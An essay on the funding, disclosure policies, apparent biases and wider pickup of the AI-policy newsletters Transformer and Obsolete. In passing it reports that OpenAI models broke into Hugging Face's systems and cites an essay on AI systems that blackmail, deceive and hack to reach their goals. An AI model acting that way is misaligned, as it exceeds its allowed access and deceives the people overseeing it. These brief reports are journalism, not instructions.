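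A writer can frame accurate facts in a way that favors one side, through the headline, the order of the quotes, or a label such as "pro-safety". Factual errors are the easiest problem for outsiders to catch, at least when the writer links to a tax return or a bill that readers can check.

An editorial firewall prevents a funder from ordering, blocking or softening a story, but an editor may still agree with the funder or wonder how a story will affect next year's grant. Disclosure helps mainly with framing and the choice of sources, because readers who know about a link can look for missing viewpoints. It helps much less with story choice, because readers see no disclosure for stories that were never written. Neither measure ensures accuracy, which requires editing, a right of reply and honest corrections. In September 2025, for example, Transformer told readers that its previous week's article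 had wrongly said SB 53 had already passed the California Assembly.

### Transformer's rules

Transformer's firewall resembles the usual one for nonprofit newsrooms. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard, which gives funders no right to review a newsroom's work and requires the newsroom to name everyone who donates $5,000 or more in a year. Transformer doesn't let funders review its work, and it links to a list of Tarbell's donors. It also promises to disclose the connection whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one.

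Transformer's rule for reporters is fairly strict. A reporter with a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse at an AI company, may not cover that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the conflict. Newton, the founder of Platformer, disclosed above his column *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Transformer would require the same disclosure on a column about the industry, and would not let a reporter in his position write about Anthropic.

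These disclosures apply only to romantic and financial relationships. Transformer says it won't disclose friendships, with good reason. Reporters on any beat become friendly with the people they talk to, and a notice about a friend at OpenAI could help the company identify a confidential source. But AI safety is an unusually small field, in which researchers, donors and lab employees attend the same conferences. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". A close friendship can make a reporter more protective of someone than a small shareholding would. Transformer's published rules don't require reporters to tell even an editor about a close friendship, though this would let someone else take the story without making the friendship public.

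Two other kinds of tie fall outside the rules. Transformer doesn't have to mention Hashim's past work for the Centre for Effective Altruism in an article about effective altruism, because a past job isn't a current financial relationship. It also doesn't have to disclose that a source receives money from the same foundation as the newsletter. This second gap matters more as safety groups take on semi-official work. OpenAI chose Redwood Research and METR, another nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. If Transformer quotes Redwood on the incident, it should tell readers that both organizations receive money from Coefficient Giving.

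Freelancers are allowed to own some shares that staff cannot. They must report conflicts of interest to their editor, who decides whether to tell readers.

The rules page gives 8 September 2025 as the date of its last update, but it includes the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation adopted that November, and contact details for Irwin, who joined the following February. Somebody has evidently edited the page without changing the date. The edits are probably harmless, but a reader checking an old article can't be sure which rules applied. Obsolete has no such page, so its readers depend on Lovely to mention conflicts when they arise.

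Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, from September 2025, includes a good example of disclosure. Senator Ted Cruz had proposed letting companies apply for exemptions from federal rules on AI, for two years at a time and up to ten in total. Hashim quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who said the bill would make any AI regulation from Congress "irrelevant". Hashim thought this was perhaps an overstatement but "directionally correct", and added in parentheses that the institute funded Transformer's publisher.

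The notice was in the right place, next to the quote. Hashim called the bill's provisions on risk assessment "pretty good" and cited Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute on how old rules could hold back new products, so he did not simply repeat the funder's view. The disclosure left out the size of the gift, which makes up less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded income. Readers had enough information to ask whether Hashim would have quoted a different critic if the funder had never given anything, though they could not tell from the disclosure.

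### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The best-known dispute over Tarbell's money was about its fellowship, which places reporters in other newsrooms and pays their salaries. Neither Transformer nor Obsolete was involved.

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, accused the company of trying to intimidate opponents while California was still debating SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported on 10 October that he said OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another small critic of OpenAI, had received a nearly identical demand, which covered all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts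 of interest or links to competitors. He added that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards.

NBC News published its own story on OpenAI's legal tactics that October. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the organizations in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure. Semafor revealed the complaint in December and wrote that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment.

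OpenAI was right that readers needed the disclosure, and NBC should have included it from the start. The story was partly about how OpenAI treated the institute, which was contributing to the organization that paid the reporter. But the link gave no reason to doubt the central facts, since Calvin and Johnston had described their subpoenas publicly and Kwon defended sending them. The disagreement was over OpenAI's motive, which can't be determined from who paid the reporter.

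The Washington Examiner made a broader accusation at about the same time. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows also covered self-harm, deepfakes, bigoted models, cheating and the energy use of data centers. The Examiner took this as a sign that donors who feared AI were paying for coverage that amplified their fears. It also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so outside money had strengthened one kind of coverage while the newsroom shrank.

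The point about layoffs is stronger than the review of topics, which has no comparison group. Reporters without any connection to Tarbell also write about deepfakes and electricity bills, and fellows whose job is to cover AI will naturally write about its regulation. Several of the subjects have little to do with the catastrophes that worry Tarbell's largest donors. The Examiner also cited research showing that negative headlines attract more readers, which is another explanation for the negative stories.

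Max Tani, who wrote the Semafor story, credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But with trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors might want to "think twice" before accepting reporters paid by a group with an ideological position on such a big story. He disclosed that Semafor had taken on a fellow of its own and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organizations and declined.

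Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, answered that fellows and their host newsrooms had complete autonomy and that Tarbell never directed their coverage. He found it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the foundation had no part in coverage decisions. She said it believed AI could bring great benefits and unprecedented risks, which she called a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

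Crosson's remark about OpenAI was fair, but his account of the firewall addresses interference, and Tani was concerned about how fellows are selected. Tarbell chooses the fellows and trains them for three months before any newsroom editor gives them an assignment. The Washington Examiner reported that Tarbell's website says it judges applicants on journalistic skill and understanding of AI, not ideology. But people disagree about what a good understanding of AI includes, and Tarbell's choices are bound to reflect its own view.

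Transformer also receives money through an intermediary. A reader who sees only Tarbell's name doesn't learn that some of the money comes from the Future of Life Institute, so the notice in the article on Cruz's bill was useful. The concern about selection applies too, because Coefficient Giving chose to support a newsletter whose outlook was already public.

The same grants have supported Transformer's reporters and the editors who check their work. In this respect Transformer is more exposed to funder influence than the fellows, whose editors at NBC draw their salaries from NBC. But Transformer is more open about its funding, since it publishes the name of its main funder, while NBC's viewers had no reason to suspect that someone else was paying the reporter. The dispute has little bearing on Obsolete, except that readers should know who supports a writer.

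### Testing the coverage for bias

If Transformer's ties to funders and the AI safety community shielded them from criticism, Transformer would go easy on Anthropic, avoid covering its own donors and treat safety advocates as neutral experts. Celia Ford's March 2026 Transformer article, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, is the best single test because it covers all three.

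Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Ford put at about $37.8 billion in total. She asked what would happen if much of this, along with donations from other employees, went to nonprofits that monitor AI companies. Those groups would depend on people whose wealth rises with Anthropic's value, and many of their staff already think like Anthropic's employees. Ford quoted Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, on the risks of paying people to hold you accountable. Transformer also published her report of a serious accusation against Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funds the newsletter. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, said the foundation had refused to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

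Ford disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder and that Jeff Kaufman, whom she quoted, had donated to Tarbell. Transformer added a notice about Longview on the day of publication and described Tarbell's donation policy in a footnote. One reader complained in the comments that Ford seemed to spend most of the article looking for reasons to worry about charity. Such criticism is a drawback for a newsletter with many readers in the AI safety community.

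The article still had gaps concerning Transformer's own ties. Ford identified Moskovitz as Coefficient Giving's biggest funder but didn't mention that he had invested in Anthropic. She also didn't mention the editor's former job in effective altruism. She named Coefficient Giving and Longview as likely recipients of Anthropic money and disclosed that both had supported Transformer or Tarbell, but didn't say that Anthropic money might therefore reach Transformer. In one passage, she was also more generous to Coefficient Giving than to the cofounders' critics, writing "to its credit" about its admission that it had too much influence over AI safety research.

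She also wrote, incorrectly, that the cofounders' pledges were worth nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. According to TNW, the foundation had directed about $7 billion by September 2026 and expected to give $2 billion that year. It had therefore given at least $5 billion before 2026, so the pledges were worth less than eight times that amount. The mistake made the funder look smaller and did not clearly benefit anyone.

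Other stories count against the idea that the newsletters protect Anthropic. Lovely's exclusive on the company's safety promises was harsher than the evidence justified, and both newsletters exaggerated the danger the authors' lawsuit posed to it. Transformer also attacked Public First Action, a safety group that received $20 million from Anthropic, for hiding its other donors.

Some coverage has also been favorable to Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Transformer asked every other frontier developer whether it would do the same and reported that none did. The question was legitimate, but the answer was bound to make Anthropic look good. Headlines about Anthropic also differ from those about OpenAI. In mid-March 2026, the industry section of Transformer's home page contained four articles. One headline called OpenAI's limits on military use "a mirage", and another, on a profile of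 Chris Lehane, called him the "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight. The headline of Ford's article was an open question about Anthropic's money, and the fourth article was an explainer on autonomous weapons. A weekly briefing published three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training was titled "The end of voluntary pauses", which seems to refer to that decision but doesn't name the company.

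This sample is far too small to prove anything, and part of the difference arose because Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon over its restrictions while OpenAI was signing a contract. Nobody appears to have done a proper test, which would compare how quickly and prominently Transformer and several unrelated outlets covered similar events at each lab, such as a weakened safety policy or a lobbying campaign.

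The evidence of a tilt toward safety advocates is stronger. *Lies and deception* is the clearest case. Hashim and Lovely faulted Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, for an undisclosed tie, but didn't mention that Dan Hendrycks, a supporter, had a link to one of the bill's sponsors. The most likely reason is that most people who worked on AI safety in 2024 knew who Hendrycks was, and a writer surrounded by them can forget that other readers don't. Although disclosing Transformer's funding wouldn't have fixed this, an editor from outside the AI safety community might have noticed the omission.

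Transformer's opinion section gives a similar impression. Transformer promises "a diverse range of perspectives", but of the four opinion pieces on its home page that March, one called for a moratorium on superintelligence research and none, judging by their headlines and summaries, argued for lighter regulation. Its closer scrutiny of Targeted Victory than of Public First adds to this impression.

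The stories suggest that the newsletters favor the cause of regulating frontier AI over any company or donor. That explains why both newsletters criticize Anthropic when it retreats from a promise but praise it, or at least make it look good, when it supports a bill, and why most of Lovely's mistakes make a company look worse, whichever company it is. The bias appears mostly in what the writers choose to investigate and how they frame it. This is a limitation, but readers can allow for it more easily than for a secret favor to a company or donor.

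### Subscribers, advertisers and access

Defenders of grant-funded journalism reply that all money creates pressure. Tani made part of this argument himself in Semafor, noting that many publishers take a cut of sales of products they recommend, and that podcasters earn more for advertisements they read aloud because listeners trust them. A newsletter funded by subscriptions has a reason to tell paying readers what they already believe. Ed Zitron's readers, for instance, mostly came to him for the view that AI companies can't make money.

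AI companies also fund journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) writes that OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American news, with $25 million in cash to newsrooms over several years. Anthropic had given nothing comparable. Some of OpenAI's money goes through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit whose AI program ProPublica has joined. OpenAI and Microsoft each put $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits into that program. The Pulitzer Center accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking".

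Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica and consults for Lenfest, as he tells his readers. He does not want newsrooms to refuse the money. He thinks good editors can resist funders, but that the temptation grows with the size of the grant, and he expects OpenAI to stop giving eventually, as Facebook did. He advises newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name the company, not just the intermediary that passed the money on. NBC's disclosure met the same standard, but only after OpenAI complained. (Tofel also writes that OpenAI spent heavily on a congressional primary in Manhattan. The money came from Leading the Future, to which OpenAI denies contributing.)

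Access can be as valuable to a reporter as money. A journalist who wants an interview with a chief executive, or an early look at a new model, has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Newton says he fears that if the podcast Hard Fork had started a little earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried would have come on and "beguiled" its hosts before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Transformer and Obsolete are less vulnerable to this because they rely heavily on public filings, leaked letters and former employees, but they run the same kind of risk with safety researchers, whose trust they need.

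The defenders' reply shows that Transformer's critics can't treat commercial newsrooms as a neutral standard, but it doesn't make Transformer any less dependent on its own funders. Tofel worries less about funding from rich individuals than from companies, partly because he expects there to be many such individuals with different motives. Transformer doesn't yet have that protection, since one foundation supplies most of its money.

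## How larger outlets use the reporting

Transformer and Obsolete have few readers compared with a national newspaper, so most people who learn of the newsletters' findings will do so elsewhere, often without hearing which newsletter reported them.

### Five routes to a wider public

A finding can travel from a newsletter in five ways:

- **Credited citation:** a larger outlet names the newsletter in its text.
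- **Link without a named credit:** the outlet attaches a hyperlink to a word or phrase, and only readers who click discover the source.
- **Independent confirmation:** reporters at a larger newsroom get the same fact from their own sources, whether or not they mention who had it first.
- **The writer's own article:** the newsletter's author publishes in a larger outlet.
- **Use by officials, courts or campaigners:** someone relies on the reporting in a letter, a court filing or a meeting.

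Linking to a source without naming it is often innocent, and Transformer does it too. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", but only the link behind the word "think" shows that the poll came from Politico. Readers can still follow the link to check the number. Going unnamed does Politico little harm, but a newsletter that few people outside its field have heard of loses a chance to become known.

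Officials' use of the reporting is the hardest to detect. An aide who reads a briefing before a meeting leaves no public trace unless a committee report or court filing later cites the source. Online arguments leave more evidence, including evidence of mistakes. After Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had not defined its next danger level, one person who had repeated the claim on two forums withdrew it and apologized for trusting the article.

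### How to trace a finding

Publication times alone are rarely enough to show which outlet reported a story first. Fortune gives publication times to the minute, but Lovely's list of Obsolete's reported stories gives only dates, so it may be impossible to tell which of two articles published on the same day came first.

The fact that a newsletter published first proves little about whether a larger outlet used its reporting if both could have used the same public source. In April 2025, Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported on a 25-page letter that the signatories had sent to two attorneys general six days earlier and made public early on the day the article appeared. Fortune published its own story by 10:08 that morning and named the website hosting the letter, so it could have worked without Obsolete's article. Similarly,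 Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, covered Miles Brundage's resignation the morning after Obsolete did, but Brundage had announced it himself.

Facts that only the newsletter had are better evidence that a larger outlet used its reporting. OpenAI's May 2025 letter to California's attorney general is now online, so a journalist can quote it without having seen Obsolete. But *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* also quotes a friendly email from OpenAI to members of the coalition it was attacking, and a former employee's angry reply to the letter. An outlet that used either would have needed Obsolete or the same source. Lovely also noticed that the lawyers had misspelled the names of two of OpenAI's directors, but this is weaker evidence because any careful reader of the letter could have spotted it.

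Wording can show which text a reporter had read. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) accused Elon Musk of leveraging his "uniquely powerful megaphone, X," in a campaign of harassment and misinformation. Lovely left out the megaphone but kept the verb, writing that Musk "leveraged" the campaign itself. A later reporter who mentions the megaphone must have got it from the letter, directly or through someone else who read it. One who repeats the garbled sentence almost certainly got it from Obsolete, since two reporters seldom make the same mistake independently.

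A shared phrase that isn't a mistake can make it look as if one outlet copied another when it didn't. Lovely and Fortune both called the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic potentially "business-ending", but the phrase came from a law professor whom any reporter could have quoted.

### Eight stories

The table applies these checks to six stories from Obsolete and two from Transformer. "None found" means that web searches found no larger outlet that followed the story, though they may have missed one. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

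| Date | Finding | First larger outlet to follow | Delay | Form of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Brundage leaves OpenAI and his team ends (Obsolete) | Fortune, though pickup is unproven | 1 day | Open |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's head of catastrophic risk changes jobs (Obsolete) | None found | None | None |
| 23 April 2025 | Open letter against OpenAI's restructuring (Obsolete) | Fortune, though pickup is unproven | Same day | Open |
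| 17 May 2025 | OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general (Obsolete) | Open | Open | Open |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's retreat from a safety promise (Obsolete) | None found | None | None |
| 25 July 2025 | Possible damages in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic (Obsolete) | Fortune, though pickup is unproven | 3 days | Open |
| 11 December 2025 | Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act (Transformer) | Axios | Same day | Named, after its own confirmation |
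| 29 January 2026 | American Resolve's payments to Targeted Victory (Transformer) | Open | Open | Open |

The RAISE Act story is the only one of the eight that a larger outlet is proven to have picked up. The stories are not a random sample, so they can't show how often larger outlets follow either newsletter, but they suggest why some stories are less likely to be picked up.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* took its main fact from a public LinkedIn post. Lovely asked further questions and learned details about a staff committee, such as its rotating chair, but few general editors would assign a story about those details. OpenAI also published a new rulebook the same day, which was a larger story for other reporters.

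The Anthropic story had more competition. Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. TIME had an interview with the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said the model might help someone make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Lovely's story compared two versions of a company policy and was unlikely to displace the interview. An editor considering a follow-up would also have had to work out whether Lovely or Anthropic was right about the policy.

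When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, Semafor named TIME in its report because an executive had explained the reasoning to TIME. Other outlets can hardly use quotes from an interview without saying where they came from. But they can redo a comparison of two public policies without crediting whoever did it first, which puts much of Lovely's work on corporate documents at a disadvantage.

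### The RAISE Act rewrite

At least three other publications picked up Transformer's story about the RAISE Act, the best-documented case of other outlets using its reporting. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, by the freelancer Issie Lapowsky, cited two unnamed people who had reviewed Governor Kathy Hochul's edits.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed the story the same day through its own sources and added that "the news was first reported in Transformer". The credit is generous by the standards of competitive reporting, but it comes near the end, after the list of changes and the governor's statement, and many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

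David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, reported the same rewrite without mentioning Transformer. A missing credit doesn't necessarily mean that a reporter copied, and Dayen's article may have appeared first. He wrote it while President Trump was still promising an executive order on state AI laws, which Transformer listed as signed in its 12 December briefing, so the two articles must have appeared close together.

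Differences between the articles also suggest that Dayen and Lapowsky reported separately. Dayen mentioned the new 15-day limit for reporting incidents and a rule about sending risk assessments every three months, but Lapowsky didn't. Only Lapowsky reported that Hochul had removed a provision aimed at companies, such as China's DeepSeek, that train small models on the output of large ones. They also disagreed about what Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, while Dayen wrote that the rewrite did exactly what the group wanted.

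All three articles contain the same sentence about New York "leading with common-sense laws" because Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, had sent the statement to each outlet. A search for matching text would wrongly flag this as copying.

Axios' confirmation may not be independent, because few people had seen the governor's edits and the same ones may have spoken to more than one reporter. Axios' source also said that the rewrite dropped the duty to report security incidents. That seems to conflict with the 15-day limit Dayen reported, and with Lapowsky's account that companies would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred. The articles agree that Hochul had replaced the act with text close to SB 53, but a reader could not have relied on any one of them for the details.

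Later that month City & State (2025), a publication on New York politics, treated Hochul's opening proposal as an established fact in its report on the final deal. It called the proposal "nearly verbatim" to the California law, as Axios had, whereas Lapowsky had written "verbatim" with "minimal changes". The shared phrase is too ordinary to prove that City & State got the fact from Axios. But an exclusive can become background information within a couple of weeks, and by then few reporters feel a need to say who had it first.

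### Transformer's claim about its citations

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that Transformer gets "regular citations" from the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Washington Post and many others. They gave no examples, although the edition links to sources for dozens of other statements. They were asking foundations for money in the same passage, so they had a reason to present the newsletter's reach favorably.

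Transformer's claim that larger outlets use its reporting is plausible. Axios named the newsletter in connection with the RAISE Act, and Gage's guide to the politics of AI used a total from Transformer's campaign finance tracker. But neither is among the three outlets that Transformer named. Its 2025 job advertisement also named the New York Times, but the advertisement is not independent evidence.

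"Regular" also implies frequency, so even one citation in each newspaper wouldn't confirm it. Transformer could settle this by publishing a list of dated links, separating uses of its findings from quotes of its editor's opinions. The distinction matters because The Washington Post might quote Hashim every month as a commentator without ever using a fact Transformer discovered.

### Articles in other outlets

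Both writers also reach a wider public by writing for larger outlets themselves. Lovely's Reletter profile lists the New York Times, Nature, BBC Future, TIME, The Verge and The Nation among the outlets he has written for. These articles carry his byline and reach a much larger audience than Obsolete does.

Lovely's article on SB 1047 for The Nation is the best example of original reporting that reached a larger outlet this way. Published in August 2024, while the bill was still before the Assembly, it included interviews with the bill's author and industry lobbyists. It immediately began to go out of date, because at about the same time eight Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill and its supporters published summaries of new amendments. Lovely covered both in an online post that reused passages from the magazine article. A newsletter is useful for this kind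 of follow-up, since a magazine is unlikely to commission a second article a day after the first.

Most of the other pieces presented arguments more than findings. Lovely's August 2025 essay for Bloomberg described AI systems that blackmail, deceive and hack in pursuit of their goals. Lovely gave Obsolete's readers a free link to the paywalled essay. Lovely summarized the August 2026 article for TIME, about an OpenAI "warning shot", as an argument that getting the AI people want takes more than safety.

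Hashim argued in the Guardian on 16 September 2026 that Trump's refusal to regulate AI was bad policy. Two days later, Hashim cited a series of polls in Transformer to argue that it was also bad politics. The evidence about voters is more useful to someone advising a candidate than the policy argument.

An outside editor decides whether a story is worth publishing and can also change what kind of article it is. MIT Technology Review invited Lovely to contribute to a set of stories on AI hype, and he told Obsolete's readers that his piece began as a feature and "evolved" into a collection of interviews. He regretted having no room for everyone he had spoken to. Larger outlets can also provide fact-checkers and lawyers, and a company is less likely to ignore a question from TIME than one from a Substack.

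Editing doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Nation printed Lovely's mistakes about SB 1047, and Obsolete's Anthropic exclusive misdescribed the company's policy even though Sid Mahanta had edited it. Even a good story editor may not know a 20-page technical policy well enough to notice what the writer has missed.

### Why larger outlets might omit credit

Reporters rarely explain why they left out a credit, so their reasons have to be inferred. The most respectable reason is that they obtained the fact themselves, as Dayen seems to have done. Some newsrooms consider a story their own once they have confirmed it, even if a competitor's article prompted them to look into it. Reporters may also not want to show readers and their own bosses that someone else was faster.

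When a newsletter publishes a document it obtained, anyone can check the story, which should make other newsrooms more willing to follow it. But it also makes it easier for them to quote the document without crediting the newsletter. Lovely put OpenAI's new charter online in October 2025, and Transformer published the draft of Trump's executive order on state AI laws that November under the headline "Here's the draft". Newsletters should still publish documents when they can do so without exposing a source, because an outlet that can't verify a finding may not use it at all.

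Grant funding gives editors another reason to hesitate before relying on a newsletter. A newspaper that cited Transformer for a claim about a super PAC might feel obliged to disclose the newsletter's funders. That takes up space in a short article and invites the subject to attack the source, as OpenAI did in its complaint to NBC. The newspaper can avoid this problem by confirming the claim independently, so that it no longer relies on the newsletter.

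Lovely's residency raises the same difficulty. His Anthropic exclusive discloses that he had received money from the Omidyar Network, which had invested in Anthropic. The connection gave him no obvious reason to criticize the company, so it does little to undermine the story. But an outlet that repeated his findings without confirming them independently would have to decide whether its readers needed to know about the connection.

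None of this shows that editors avoid these newsletters because of their funders. Axios credited Transformer without mentioning its funders, and the two stories for which searches found no follow-up coverage faced more ordinary obstacles.

### Officials or a large audience

Transformer is written for decision-makers and says its subscribers include staff "across Congress, the executive branch, and frontier AI companies." It doesn't say how many of these staff subscribe or how often they open the email.

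Reaching these readers directly matters most when a story contains facts they don't already have. An aide about to meet Nathan Leamer can use Transformer's article on American Resolve's tax returns that same afternoon, even if no newspaper picks it up. An analysis of a lobbyist's false claim about a bill is similarly useful, and publishing it before the vote matters more than reaching a large audience.

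For two of the most important exclusives, the officials who would make the decisions already had the documents. OpenAI's lawyers had written to California's attorney general two days before Obsolete published the letter. Governor Hochul had sent her edits to the legislature on a Tuesday, and Transformer reported them that Thursday. The reports were news to everyone else, including advocates who wanted to object and reporters who could ask questions, so wider coverage mattered more than whether the governor or the attorney general subscribed.

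Hochul's office reacted to the attention. Devoe at first declined to discuss the details with Transformer but later sent it and the other outlets the statement about common-sense laws, which did not deny the rewrite. Legislators then won back some stricter provisions, contrary to the prediction of one of Lapowsky's sources, who had described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." The publicity may have helped them, but the sponsors had good reason to fight for the bill anyway.

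A large audience also matters because elected officials want to be reelected. In the September 2026 briefing, Hashim cited polling in which 60 percent of voters wanted AI development to slow down for safety, even if China got ahead. But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important, so an aide who agrees with everything in Transformer may still advise a senator to focus on the cost of living.
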